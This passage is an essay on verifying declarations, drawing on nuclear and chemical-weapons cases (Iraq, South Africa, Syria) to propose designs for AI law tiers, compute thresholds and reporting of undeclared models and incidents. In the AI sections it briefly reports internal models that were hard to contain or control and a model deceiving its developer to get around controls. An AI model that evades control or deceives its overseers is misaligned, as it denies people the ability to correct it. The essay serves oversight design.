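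Within 30 days of joining the Chemical Weapons Convention, each state had to declare whether it possessed chemical weapons, even if it had none. Declaring none takes an official a few minutes, but it puts on record a claim that can later prove false.

### An exemption that the IAEA could not check

The nuclear system's small quantities protocol shows what can go wrong when the lighter tier includes no such statement. Its purpose is sensible, since it spares poor countries without reactors from running an accounting system designed for countries with dozens.

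*How States Benefit from Amending or Rescinding Small Quantities Protocols*, by Noah Mayhew and Ksenia Pirnavskaia of the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation, traces the history of the small quantities protocol. Under the original 1974 text, a state qualified if it had no nuclear material in a nuclear facility and its total stayed below limits in the standard safeguards agreement. Those limits are 1 kg of plutonium or enriched uranium (with a discount for lower enrichment), 10 tons of natural uranium, and 20 tons each of thorium and the most depleted uranium. Some of these limits are generous, since 10 tons of natural uranium is a full significant quantity.

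The text then suspended most reporting and all inspections. A state with the protocol did not have to submit an initial report listing all the nuclear material on its territory, and the IAEA lost its right to carry out the ad hoc and special inspections that could have checked the list. A state qualified by having little material, and in practice the IAEA granted the protocol whenever it had no information that called the state's eligibility into question. Such information would usually have come from the initial report and inspections, which the protocol suspended.

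The IAEA's yearly implementation report for 2003 pointed out the defect. In September 2005 the agency's Board of Governors concluded that the protocol was too easy to get and suspended too many duties. The Board chose to narrow the exemption rather than abolish it, and the IAEA's General Conference later welcomed the decision. The revised text still exempts small states from most of the routine accounting.

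| | Original text (1974) | Revised text (2005) |
|---|---|---|
| Initial report of all nuclear material | Suspended | Required |
| Inspections | Suspended | The IAEA may inspect |
| Notice of a new nuclear facility | Six months before nuclear material arrives | When the state decides to build |
| Who may have the protocol | States with small amounts and no material in a facility | The same states, if they also plan no facility |

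The notice rule matters almost as much as the report. A reactor takes years to build, and under the original protocol the IAEA might not officially learn of one until it was nearly ready for fuel. Saudi Arabia still had the original protocol while it built its first research reactor, near Riyadh.

#### Twenty years of letters

The Board could change the standard text, but it could not rewrite agreements already in force. Each state had to accept the new version in a letter, usually from its foreign minister or head of state, and the change became official only when the IAEA received and acknowledged the paper original. The agency wrote to every state concerned and offered help.

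Progress was slow. In April 2022, nearly 17 years after the decision, 26 of the 96 states with working protocols still had the original text. By June 2025, 86 states had the revised text and 13 had the original, according to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025).

The 2026 edition of Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor has the latest count, for the end of 2025. It also gives 13 for the original text, but it includes the Cook Islands and Niue, which come under New Zealand's old agreement and which the IAEA leaves out. By the IAEA's method, the number had fallen to 11, because Grenada and Kyrgyzstan had switched in the second half of the year. The 11 are Barbados, Bhutan, Dominica, Guyana, Kiribati, Myanmar, Nepal, Samoa, Solomon Islands, Trinidad and Tobago, and Yemen. Some of them still had the original text in June 2026, when the EU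 told the Board that the matter was urgent. Australia urged them to change or give up their protocols "as soon as possible" in *Agenda item 5(c): The Safeguards Implementation Report for 2025* (2026), a statement by its Permanent Mission to the United Nations in Vienna.

Few of these countries seem to want nuclear weapons. A likelier explanation for most is that nobody in government has the time or a reason to act. Several ministries may have to approve the letter, and Mayhew and Pirnavskaia observe that the process benefits greatly from a "safeguards champion", someone inside the government who understands the issue and pushes it through. At the end of 2021, a quarter of all states with working protocols had not named a contact for safeguards questions. Myanmar and Yemen have also had to deal with civil wars.

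The Board set no date after which the old text would lapse. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons does set a deadline, though for a bigger task. A member without nuclear arms that lacks a comprehensive safeguards agreement has 18 months to bring one into force. The deadline has applied to Guinea-Bissau, Palestine and Timor-Leste, and all three now have agreements. Three cases are not many, and states that choose to join a disarmament treaty are probably keener than average. Still, 20 years of sending letters without a deadline is a good argument for an expiry date.

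#### Withholding the conclusion

For a long time the IAEA drew yearly conclusions about states on the old text, while warning that this was becoming harder. It has since stopped. It says it stopped because the text removes both the requirement for an initial report and the agency's right to verify, and because so much time has passed since the Board offered a replacement.

The refusal imposes no penalty, but it ends a benefit of the exemption, which had allowed a state to receive a favourable finding without disclosing anything. A state now has to supply the minimum evidence to receive that finding.

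The refusal's effect is hard to judge. The number of states on the old text fell from 26 to 11 between April 2022 and the end of 2025, but the IAEA was also expanding its practical help during that time, and some states may have been about to change anyway. The IAEA could perhaps have stopped issuing such findings much earlier, since a finding based on almost no evidence was no sounder in 2006 than in 2024.

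### The tiers in AI law

The same design problem arises in AI law. Most AI laws place developers in tiers by computing power (the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model), revenue or both.

California's Senate Bill 53 has applied since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, and *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) describes its main duties. The law firm Morrison Foerster analyses Illinois's SB 315 in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). In the European Union, the AI Act sets the tiers, and the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) gives companies that sign it a detailed way to comply.

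| Rule | What puts a developer in the upper tier | Main duties in that tier |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Having trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations, and yearly revenue above $500 million | Publish a safety framework and summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments |
| New York RAISE Act | For a frontier developer, yearly revenue above $500 million | Publish a safety framework and report critical incidents within 72 hours |
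| Illinois SB 315 | Being a large frontier developer | Undergo a yearly independent audit, starting in 2028 |
| EU Code of Practice | Offering a model with "systemic risk", which the AI Act presumes above 10^25 operations | Assess and reduce severe risks, secure the model and report serious incidents |

California also has a middle tier. A developer that passes the computing threshold but earns less than $500 million does not have to publish a safety framework. It must publish a basic report with each new frontier model and report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. In Europe, the code's transparency and copyright chapters apply to providers of general-purpose models more widely, while its safety chapter applies only to those whose models pose systemic risk.

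Computing power is a rough proxy for how dangerous a model might be, and revenue for how much paperwork its developer can handle. The revenue test protects small companies, but a company can have a lot of money and little revenue. Safe Superintelligence, an AI company founded in 2024, raised billions of dollars from investors before it had a product to sell. If such a company trained the world's most capable model, California would not require a safety framework from it because its revenue would be too low. A test based on spending would fit better. An earlier version of New York's bill covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing power for frontier models.

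The laws also differ in how firmly they rely on the number. In California, a model trained with slightly less than 10^26 operations is outside the definition, however capable it is. The EU treats its threshold as a presumption, so a provider above 10^25 can argue that its model poses no systemic risk. The European Commission can also place a model in the upper tier because of its abilities or reach, even if it falls below the threshold. Companies may find this discretion unpredictable, but it reduces the damage a badly chosen threshold can do.

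### What the computing threshold misses

In December 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) gave regulators a reason to doubt the higher threshold. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used fewer than 10^26 operations. He added that public estimates of their training compute had typically been too high.

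*backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, points to a clarification from Anthropic's Sam McCandlish that the figure includes both pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text, and later stages such as reinforcement learning, which trains a model through rewards. California's definition also counts the later stages, so a figure for pretraining alone would have understated the total that California counts. A reply to the post notes that "most" leaves room for the largest models to have exceeded the line.

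That room affects the company's legal position. California's upper tier applies to any developer that has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, so one such model keeps Anthropic's framework duty in place. The duty to publish a report at release, however, applies to each model separately. The law would not require a report for a Claude model that led its field but was trained with 8 × 10^25 operations. Anthropic publishes such reports anyway, but a rule that works only for companies that would have complied voluntarily is of limited use. A rival that never trained a model above the threshold would have neither duty.

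Europe's threshold is a tenth of California's, and would cover that model and miss only those below it. But Kaplan, as quoted by backslashN, said that many models used "considerably less" than 10^26.

Lowering the threshold helps for a while. Suppose that better methods cut the computing power needed for a given ability to one sixth each year. A model that needs 10^26 operations today could be matched next year with about 1.7 × 10^25, and a model of the same ability would fall below the European threshold after roughly 15 months. Meanwhile, the lower threshold would cover more and more developers whose models were ordinary by then. California expects this problem, since its Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions every year from 2027.

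A threshold based on results, such as OpenAI's proposed perplexity limits, might last longer because efficient and wasteful developers would reach it at the same level of performance. But Kaplan points out that perplexity does not depend on reinforcement learning, where models learn much of what makes them useful for science and coding. Two models with the same perplexity could differ greatly in what they help people do.

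Kaplan's remark about public estimates may be a bigger problem for a verifier than the threshold itself. Outsiders had been overestimating the computing power of some of the best-studied models. A regulator that assigned tiers from those estimates would have put some models in the wrong tier, and would not have known about the mistake until the company chose to correct it. California requires no yearly figure from a developer that says it is below the threshold.

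The EU comes closer to requiring one. Providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, including the computing power used in training, and give it to the EU's AI Office on request. But the AI Act exempts open-source models from this duty unless they pose systemic risk. Providers of models in the lower tier therefore need not keep documents that would help show which tier a model belongs in, which is close to the mistake of 1974.

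The gap is smaller than it was for nuclear material, because anyone can download an open model and count its parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it. A standard approximation is that pretraining takes six operations per parameter for each token, or fragment of text, that the model learns from. A model with 70 billion parameters would need about 6.3 × 10^24 operations for 15 trillion tokens, which is below the European threshold, and 1.26 × 10^25 for 30 trillion, which is above it. Counting parameters can't distinguish these cases, and only the developer knows for certain how many tokens it used. Providers must notify the Commission when they cross the threshold, and the Commission can demand information, but it first has to suspect that something is wrong.

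### The duty that a waiver must leave in place

Before granting a party lighter duties, a designer can ask what fact entitles the party to them and how the verifier would find out if that fact were false. The duty that lets the verifier check has to remain one that all parties share. For states with little nuclear material, that duty is the initial report, and under the Montreal Protocol it is reporting data on production and trade. For an AI developer below a computing threshold, it would be stating how much computing power its largest training run used.

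This duty usually takes little work, because a party that qualifies for the exemption has little to report. The island with one hospital would write "50 kg of depleted uranium, used as shielding" and sign it. A developer with trade secrets could report a range instead of an exact figure, such as 10^24 to 10^25 operations for its largest run, and let an inspector confirm the range from its records. The range has to be narrower for parties closer to the threshold, which is fair because those are the parties that could benefit from a false answer.

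A statement alone is not enough, since a party that would cheat on the full duties would also lie on a one-line form. The revised nuclear protocol restored both the report and the right to inspect. Most small states will see few inspectors, but the possibility of an inspection makes a false statement risky.

A party's entitlement to an exemption can also change, for example if a state decides to build a reactor or a start-up orders enough chips for a much larger model. The party should have to give notice when it makes that decision, because an annual report may arrive after the dangerous work has begun. Exemptions also need an expiry date, because one could otherwise go unreviewed for 20 years if nothing changes.

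A clause that combines these points might read:

> A party may claim the lighter tier for two years at a time. To claim it, the party declares the quantity that sets the tier, even if that quantity is zero, and allows the verifier to check it. The party notifies the verifier within 30 days of any decision that would take it over the limit. If the party files no declaration, the verifier may visit and make the count itself.

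The last sentence provides for a visit to parties that cannot manage even a short form. The island would only have to let an inspector into the hospital with a set of scales. Imposing the full duties on any party that files nothing may be right for a large company, but nobody on the island could carry them out.

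## Finding out whether a party has declared everything

An audit of declared items, however thorough, covers only what the party chose to list. If the island also keeps undeclared uranium in a warehouse, its hospital's shielding will still weigh 50 kg, so weighing the shielding won't reveal the other uranium.

Visiting other places at random hardly helps. Suppose a country has hidden a workshop in one of 10,000 buildings large enough to hold it. Inspectors who visit 50 of them at random in a year have a 0.5 percent chance of visiting the right one. If outside information first narrows the candidates to 100, 50 visits give them a 50 percent chance. Checking completeness therefore depends mostly on what the verifier knows before the visits begin.

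### Iraq's undeclared programme

Iraq ratified the NPT in 1969, and through the 1980s IAEA inspectors regularly checked reactor fuel at the Tuwaitha research centre near Baghdad. The declared material was where Iraq said it was. Meanwhile, Iraqi scientists were working on several ways to enrich uranium, mainly with calutrons, which separate isotopes using large magnets. Some of this work took place at Tuwaitha, in buildings that the inspectors had no routine right to enter.

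After the Gulf War of 1991, the United Nations Security Council gave the IAEA far wider powers in Iraq, including the right to search undeclared sites. Iraq's first declarations that April left out its enrichment programme. In June, acting on intelligence from foreign governments, inspectors went to a military site near Fallujah. Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots, but the inspectors photographed trucks driving away with calutron parts. Iraq admitted to the enrichment work in early July. In September, inspectors in Baghdad found documents about bomb design. Iraqi forces held the inspectors in a car park for four days after they refused to hand the documents back.

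The IAEA's agreement with Iraq had always covered undeclared material, and it allowed special inspections outside the declared facilities. But the agency had almost no information about where to request one. It gained the powers it used in 1991 only after Iraq's military defeat, and few other governments would have accepted them, so the IAEA needed a version that states would agree to in peacetime.

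### What the Additional Protocol adds

The IAEA's Board approved the model text of the Additional Protocol in May 1997.

| | Comprehensive safeguards agreement | What the Additional Protocol adds |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Nuclear material and the facilities that hold it | Uranium mines, research on the fuel cycle that uses no nuclear material, the manufacture of parts such as centrifuge rotors, exports of specialised equipment, and plans for the next ten years |
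| Access at nuclear sites | Mostly agreed points in declared facilities | Any building on the site, normally with 24 hours' notice, or as little as two hours if inspectors are already there |
| Access elsewhere | Special inspections, which the IAEA has rarely requested | Environmental samples at any place the IAEA names, though a state that cannot grant access may offer another way to answer the question |

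The new reports cover things that a secret plant would need. A state that makes centrifuge rotors but declares no enrichment would have to explain what the rotors are for. The export reports are useful because they come from a state other than the one being checked. If one state reports selling specialised equipment to another, the IAEA can check whether the buyer has declared a plant that would use it.

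In environmental sampling, an inspector wipes a surface with a cotton cloth, and a laboratory checks the cloth for particles too small to see. A single uranium particle can show the level of enrichment. If a plant declares that it enriches to 5 percent and the cloth picks up particles enriched to 60 percent, either the declaration is wrong or the particles came from elsewhere, perhaps on second-hand equipment.

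Inspectors still cannot search wherever they like. Before seeking access because of an inconsistency, the IAEA must normally give the state a chance to explain it. The protocol also binds only states that accept it, and a state with a secret programme has a good reason to reject it.

### Comparing the declaration with a second account

A verifier can build its own account of what a party has been doing and compare it with the party's declaration. It can use this same method for uranium, nerve gas or AI models.

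1. List what the activity needs and what it leaves behind. An enrichment plant needs uranium, special parts, electricity and trained engineers, and it leaves depleted uranium and stray particles.
2. Collect evidence of each from trade records, satellite images, samples, documents and interviews, and note who could have altered it.
3. Estimate from this evidence what a complete declaration would contain, preferably before studying the real one. An analyst who reads the declaration first may unconsciously fit the evidence to it.
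4. Compare the two, and turn every difference into a numbered and dated question to the party.
5. Check each answer against evidence that the party did not supply, and close the question only if the answer explains the mismatch.

Most mismatches have innocent causes. For example, an exporter records the day a shipment left and the importer records the day it arrived, or a clerk confuses pounds with kilograms. The number of unresolved mismatches is therefore weak evidence of cheating. The party's explanations are more informative, particularly if it changes its story whenever inspectors disprove the last one.

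Outside evidence can also be wrong. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the United States gave the IAEA letters that appeared to show Iraq buying uranium from Niger. The agency found that they were forgeries, and one carried the name of a minister who had left office years earlier. Inspectors had missed a real nuclear weapons programme in Iraq in the 1980s. By 2003 several governments were sure that Iraq had an active one, but American searchers found none after the invasion. Three reports of a secret plant may all come from one defector, so a verifier needs to know where each report came from before counting it as separate evidence.

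### How inspectors reconstructed South Africa's past

South Africa built six nuclear weapons, dismantled them and joined the NPT in July 1991. The initial report it sent to the IAEA that October listed its highly enriched uranium but did not mention the bombs that had contained it. President F. W. de Klerk revealed them in March 1993. The report may well still have been complete, because the treaty required an account of the material, not its history.

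Adolf von Baeckmann, Garry Dillon and Demetrius Perricos, who worked on the case for the IAEA, described it in *Nuclear Verification in South Africa* (1995). The government let inspectors visit any place connected with the former weapons programme, see the enrichment plant's old operating records and interview former staff. After de Klerk's announcement, the inspectors also examined the workshops where the bombs had been made and watched workers fill in two test shafts in the Kalahari Desert. The government had already destroyed the weapon designs but had kept records of the uranium.

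The inspectors had to work out how much highly enriched uranium the plant could have produced over its lifetime. Enrichment moves uranium-235 around without creating any, so the amounts must balance:

> uranium-235 in the feed = uranium-235 in the product + uranium-235 in the waste + losses

If the records show more uranium-235 entering the plant than leaving it, the difference may be an error or hidden material. The first calculations for South Africa left an apparent gap. After more work on the records and the waste, the IAEA concluded in 1993 that the plant's possible output was consistent with the declared amount.

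A finding of "consistent" leaves room for error. Suppose, with invented figures, that a plant processed 400 tons of natural uranium and nearly all of it ended up as waste. If the waste contains 0.01 percentage points less uranium-235 than the records show, another 40 kg of uranium-235 must have gone elsewhere. That is 1.6 significant quantities, and a measurement error of that size would be easy to make in an old plant.

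South Africa's case was persuasive because many records were consistent with one another. Operators had written them over more than a decade for ordinary purposes, and former staff could explain the unusual entries. It would have been very hard to forge a whole set that also matched the physical waste. Even so, the IAEA did not reach the broader conclusion for South Africa until around 2010.

### Syria's declaration, 2013 to 2026

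Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in September 2013 under threat of American air strikes. Weeks earlier, rockets filled with sarin had killed an estimated 1,400 people in Ghouta, near Damascus. The government submitted its declaration on 23 October. The OPCW-UN Joint Mission oversaw the removal of the declared chemicals and closed in September 2014. Its website credits it with "the timely elimination of the Syrian chemical weapons programme", though that could only be true of the programme Syria had declared.

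Inspectors already had reasons to doubt Syria's declaration. The amounts they found differed from the declared amounts, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Syria's Chemical Weapons*, and Syria revised its declaration more than once in 2014. One late addition was a production facility that an expert quoted in Arms Control Today's *Syria Declares More Chemical Facilities* linked to the poison ricin. Syria also said it had no records to support its figures. SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute, reported at the time that the United States was "profoundly skeptical" of this claim.

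In April 2014 the OPCW formed a team of experts to resolve gaps in Syria's declaration. The OPCW's *Declaration Assessment Team* describes a method close to the one above, involving more than 150 technical meetings, 70 interviews and 160 samples. Under this pressure Syria admitted to another production facility, four more research sites, several thousand more munitions and research on five more chemical agents.

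By September 2021 Syria had amended its declaration 17 times, and 20 issues were still open, according to Al-Bab's *Syria escalates non-cooperation over chemical weapons* (2021). An honest party that finds an old crate in a storeroom should also amend its declaration, so it matters whether the party or the investigators made the discovery. Syria's amendments followed discoveries by the investigators, which suggests that the government was conceding what they could already prove.

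#### Suspension

In March 2017, more than two years after the declared chemicals had left the country, the Syrian air force dropped sarin on the town of Ltamenah. OPCW investigators attributed the attack to the air force in April 2020, and the OPCW's 41-member Executive Council inferred that Syria still had sarin. In July 2020 the Council gave Syria 90 days to declare the facilities behind the Ltamenah attacks and all its remaining weapons, and to settle the open issues in its declaration. Syria did none of this. That December, Damascus and its allies still insisted that the stockpile had gone by 2014, according to the United Nations' *Syria’s Chemical Weapons Declaration Cannot Be Considered Accurate, Complete*.

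In April 2021 the member states voted 87 to 15, with 34 abstentions, to suspend some of Syria's rights (Asharq Al-Awsat, *OPCW Votes to Suspend Syria's Rights*). Syria could no longer vote, stand for election to the Council or hold office in the organisation, but it still had to declare and destroy its weapons.

Evidence also went missing. In July 2021 Syria told the OPCW that Israeli missiles had hit an underground site called al-Nasiriyah 1, the subject of one of the open issues. It later said the strike had destroyed two cylinders from a 2018 chlorine attack in Douma. Inspectors had last seen the cylinders at another site about 60 km away and had asked Syria not to move them.

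#### After the government fell

Rebels overthrew President Bashar al-Assad in December 2024, and the new government let the inspectors back in. The OPCW already knew of 26 declared locations and suspected more than 100 others. The February 2026 edition of the OPCW's monthly report, *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme*, lets readers compare the first year of cooperation with the earlier period.

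| | Declaration Assessment Team, from 2014 | March 2025 to February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Site visits | More than 40 | More than 20 sites |
| Samples | More than 160 | 19 |
| Documents | More than 100 | More than 6,000, plus 34 boxes awaiting analysis |

The inspectors took far fewer samples than before but obtained about sixty times as many documents. They could also interview former weapons experts who no longer had to answer to Assad. Unlike a sample, which shows what was on one surface, a storeroom ledger can show inspectors which other buildings to visit.

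In May 2026 inspectors went to several undeclared sites in central Syria and near the northern coast. They found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets, along with chemicals, equipment and thousands of pages of documents, according to the OPCW's May report. By early June the Syrian government had handed over more than 60,000 pages, according to *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* (Flatoff, 2026).

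Syria amended its declaration on 15 June. According to a UN disarmament official's briefing in the United Nations' *The situation in the Middle East* (2026), the amendment added a production facility, two storage sites, empty munitions and a chemical used to make nerve agents. In August inspectors confirmed that the stored items matched the new declaration and watched the destruction of 42 aerial bombs, the first Syrian munitions destroyed under OPCW verification since 2014.

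Evidence can be lost even when a party cooperates. In August 2025, former weapons experts told the OPCW about 75 undeclared cylinders near Aleppo. Safety and security conditions delayed the inspectors' visit until late January. When they arrived, officials first said the cylinders were gone, then said someone had taken them to a scrapyard on 24 December. At the scrapyard, the inspectors saw pieces that might have come from gas cylinders. The Syrian army opened an investigation. The cylinders may have been lost through ordinary disorder, but it is probably no longer possible to verify them. A verifier that receives a tip like this should at least ask for guards, or for cameras and seals, the same day.

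#### Which warnings were right

Several of the early warnings hold up well against the later evidence.

| Warning | Later evidence |
|---|---|
| 2014: Syria says that it has no records to support its declaration | By June 2026 the new government has handed over more than 60,000 pages |
| 2015: Inspectors find traces of sarin and VX, another nerve agent, at an undeclared military site | In June 2026 Syria declares another production facility and a nerve agent ingredient |
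| 2017: Aircraft drop sarin after Syria has supposedly given up its stockpile | In 2026 inspectors find undeclared bombs of a type that, according to the United States, resembles those used that year |

The matches are not exact. For example, the newly declared plant may have no connection with the 2015 traces. The finds are also better evidence that undeclared weapons existed than of their quantity. The munitions Syria declared in June were empty, but the open issues include potentially large quantities of chemical agent. Assad's forces may have used or destroyed that agent, Israeli air strikes may have hit some of it, or it may still be in storage.

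Before 2025 the OPCW could use samples and contradictions to show that Syria's declaration was false, but it could not say what a true one would contain. To do that, it needed to know where the stores were and how much had gone into them. That information was in Syrian files and known to people who could not speak freely. In ten years the OPCW resolved seven of 26 issues.

Russia blames the OPCW for the delay. In September 2026, Russia's delegate told the Security Council that the file could have closed much earlier if OPCW staff had acted in good faith. The bombs found in May are strong evidence against this, because closing the file in 2020 would have meant certifying a false declaration. The delegate made a more reasonable point in June, when he questioned how quickly the OPCW was assigning blame, according to UN News' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026). Syria's new government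 has reasons to expose its predecessor, so inspectors need to document where each item came from and who handled it. They can also send samples to independent laboratories, as the OPCW does.

#### Rights restored with questions open

The 2021 decision said that Syria would regain its rights once it had completed everything demanded in 2020. It had not done so by July 2026. Fadel Abdulghany's *The Restoration of Syria's Institutional Rights* explains that in November 2025 the members let the Executive Council restore the rights on the basis of progress instead. The Council did so by consensus on 9 July 2026, although 19 of the 26 issues had still been open on 29 June.

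Abdulghany, who heads the Syrian Network for Human Rights, stresses that the decision does not certify the declaration as complete. This distinction matters to anyone designing a similar system, because a party can be given rights for its present conduct, while the completeness of its declaration also depends on events that its present government may know little about. Syria's ambassador to the OPCW, Mohamad Katoub, told Arms Control Today that he did not expect a completely accurate declaration to be possible. His government inherited a programme whose managers had tried to hide it, and war has since damaged some of the sites.

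Reconstruction is also expensive. By May 2026 states had given or pledged €64.3 million to the OPCW's fund for its Syria missions, on top of more than €48 million for destroying the declared weapons in 2013 and 2014.

### Undeclared AI models, training runs and incidents

An AI company can leave a training run, a safety incident or an internal-only model out of its declaration. Internal-only models are already a practical concern. In November 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that Anthropic and OpenAI had models far more powerful than their public ones. Axios said these models had been hard to contain or control in internal tests, and that staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

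This shows that a list of released models can leave out the most capable ones, but not that either company broke a reporting rule. The report came from employees, and an outsider has no good way to learn from it how many such models exist, what they can do or which tests they failed.

California's Senate Bill 53 partly closes this gap by requiring large developers to periodically send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessments they make of catastrophic risks from using their models internally. But if a company never assessed a model, the summary would leave it out, and the office would have no list of models to check for omissions. A better rule would require a confidential list of every model above a set capability or computing threshold, including those the company never intends to release.

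#### A balance sheet for computing power

Training runs leave fewer physical traces than enrichment, but they do use chips and electricity. A verifier could therefore draw up a balance like the one for South Africa's uranium:

> available computing power = declared training + other experiments + service to customers + idle time

Suppose a company has 100,000 chips that each sustain 4 × 10^14 operations per second, a realistic rate for Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022. Together they could complete a training run of 10^26 operations in about 29 days, or twelve runs in a year. If the company declares two, the other five-sixths of its capacity needs an explanation. Serving customers could easily account for it, but overstating this use by only 8 percent of total capacity could hide a whole run.

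Smaller runs are easier to hide, and most of Anthropic's 2026 models needed less than 10^26 operations. A company could also split a run between data centres or rent chips through another firm. Distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's outputs, can produce a capable model with much less computing power.

Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes a more direct check. Chips would occasionally record a hash, a short digital fingerprint, of the model weights they were processing. Inspectors would examine a sample of chips, and the developer would have to match every fingerprint to a declared training run. An unmatched fingerprint would suggest an undeclared run, much as an unexplained uranium particle suggests undeclared nuclear work. The scheme requires trustworthy recording on the chips and a reliable register of who owns them, and neither exists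 on the necessary scale.

Until they do, a verifier has to combine weaker sources.

| Source | What it can reveal | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Chip sales and customs records | How much computing power a company could have | They miss smuggled or rented chips and do not show what the chips did |
| Satellite images and power permits | The size of a data centre and when it was built | Several companies may share the building |
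| Cloud providers' records | Who rented chips, how many and for how long | They miss hardware that developers own, and some providers are also investors in their customers |
| Employees | The existence of internal models and unreported incidents | Each sees only part of the company, and speaking out may cost them their job |
| Users and outside researchers | Failures of released models | They cannot see internal ones |

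Employees are probably the best source of information about internal models at present, as former weapons experts were in Syria. Senate Bill 53 protects whistleblowers, but its main protections cover staff responsible for handling the risk of critical safety incidents. A data centre engineer who noticed an undeclared run would have to rely on California's more general whistleblower law. A standard that depends on employees should protect all of them, including contractors, and let them contact the verifier directly.

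#### Incidents that nobody files

When a company files no incident reports, it is hard to tell whether it had no incidents or didn't report them, as with any other silent party. The legal definition of an incident can also exclude events that outsiders would want to know about. Under California's law, a model's deception of its developer to get around controls is reportable only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and clearly increases catastrophic risk. Much of the behaviour in the November reporting came from internal tests, so it might never appear in an incident report even if the company followed the law exactly.

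For released models, a verifier can estimate the number of missing reports with a method that biologists use to count fish. Suppose a company reports 12 incidents in a year, outside researchers independently find 10, and 4 appear on both lists. The company therefore reported 40 percent of the incidents the researchers found. If it also reported 40 percent of all incidents, the total would be 30 (12 divided by 0.4). The two lists together contain 18 different incidents, which leaves about 12 that neither side recorded.

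The estimate assumes that appearing on one list does not make an incident more likely to appear on the other. But a public failure is easy for researchers to find and hard for a company to leave out. This makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low, so 30 would be closer to a minimum. For a model that is never released outside the company, the researchers' list is empty and the calculation is impossible.

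## Checking parties that have secrets to protect

A verifier that looks harder for undeclared activity also sees more of a party's other affairs. An inspector searching a military base for nerve gas may notice how few guards it has. A tester looking for an unreported training run may learn how a company trains its best model, which its rivals want to know. So even a party that complies fully can have good reason to keep inspectors out.

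### The trade-off between transparency and security

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that states seldom agree to limit their weapons mainly because it is hard to monitor an agreement without revealing too much. Monitoring has to be open enough to deter cheating, but reveal so little else that the monitoring state would rather keep the agreement than use what it has learned to attack or out-arm the other side. An agreement is possible only if some level of openness meets both conditions.

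Suppose, with invented figures, that a state would gain 30 by cheating undetected and lose 20 if the monitors caught it. The state no longer expects to gain from cheating once the chance of detection reaches 60 percent, because 0.6 × 20 equals 0.4 × 30. Monitoring can therefore be far from perfect and still deter cheating. But if reaching 60 percent requires giving inspectors so much access that they also learn where to aim their missiles, the state will refuse them even if it does not intend to cheat.

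Between the world wars, the naval powers agreed to limit battleships, which spies and newspapers could count in the shipyards. Limits on armies and aircraft would have required inspectors, and Britain, which wanted to hide a shortage of weapons, resisted them. The Admiralty warned that some British stocks had fallen to "a dangerously low level", which was acceptable only as long as other countries didn't know.

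Saddam Hussein feared inspectors because the office that hid Iraq's weapons programmes also guarded him. American officials took his obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons, although Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996.

A better inspection method can sometimes make an agreement possible. In the early 1980s the United States proposed "anytime anywhere" inspections to enforce a ban on intermediate-range missiles, but then realised it didn't want Soviet inspectors in its own plants on those terms. It later proposed watching a single Soviet missile factory, with a sensor that showed whether a departing missile was of a banned type but hid the details of permitted ones. Both sides signed the treaty in 1987, knowing that some cheating could escape detection. The sensor was only part of the reason they signed, because Soviet leaders had also decided that their generals were mostly protecting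 themselves from embarrassment.

The trade-off is harsher for AI than for uranium enrichment in one respect, because a person who copies a model's weights has the whole product, while an enrichment plant is too large to carry away. Most questions about compliance can still be answered without giving anyone the weights.

### What a party shows, to whom and in what form

A party can choose separately which facts to disclose, who sees them, and in what form. For example, a developer might test whether its model would help a novice make a pathogen. It could publish the test date and whether the model stayed under the threshold, give a regulator the score and the method, and let one security-cleared tester read the questions and answers. Publishing the questions could help a novice and would let other developers train their models to pass.

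| Route | Who sees the evidence | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publication | Everyone | Rivals, researchers and journalists can find mistakes | Parties leave out whatever would embarrass them or help an attacker |
| Confidential filing | An authority | The party can give far more detail | Outsiders have to trust the authority's competence and independence |
| Inspection without disclosure | An inspector, who reports only a conclusion | The inspector can compare the claim with the real thing | Nobody else can easily repeat the check |

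A system can combine these routes. Under the OPCW's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information*, member states routinely receive each other's declarations, so Pakistan's government can read India's. The public gets only general information unless the state concerned agrees to release more.

### Chinese AI companies and their regulator

Chinese AI companies publish little about safety, and outside raters mark them down for it. The companies tell their own government much more. Since August 2023, a company that wants to offer the Chinese public a generative AI service capable of influencing opinion has had to carry out a security assessment and file it with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator.

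A 2024 technical standard set numerical thresholds for the assessment. Staff had to check at least 4,000 randomly chosen items of training data by hand and find at least 96 percent acceptable. The model had to give acceptable answers to at least 90 percent of a sample of 1,000 or more test questions. By the end of 2024 the regulator had registered 302 services. It publishes their names but not the assessments.

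These tests have clearer units and thresholds than most published Western frameworks, so the companies' silence does not mean they lack oversight. But the standard focuses on political content, discrimination, privacy and similar harms, and has no numerical test for whether a model helps with biological weapons. The filing rules also exempt models that a company does not offer to the public, so they do not cover the kind of internal model that worries employees at American companies.

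The US government cannot read these files, and the Chinese government cannot read what OpenAI shares with US officials, so a confidential filing reassures only those who trust the authority that receives it.

Regulators could narrow this gap without making individual files public. They could publish the blank form, the pass marks and the number of applications they rejected. A regulator that has turned down 40 of 340 applications has given some evidence that it reads them. A body that both governments accept could also check a random sample of files on the regulator's premises, reporting only whether each contained the required tests.

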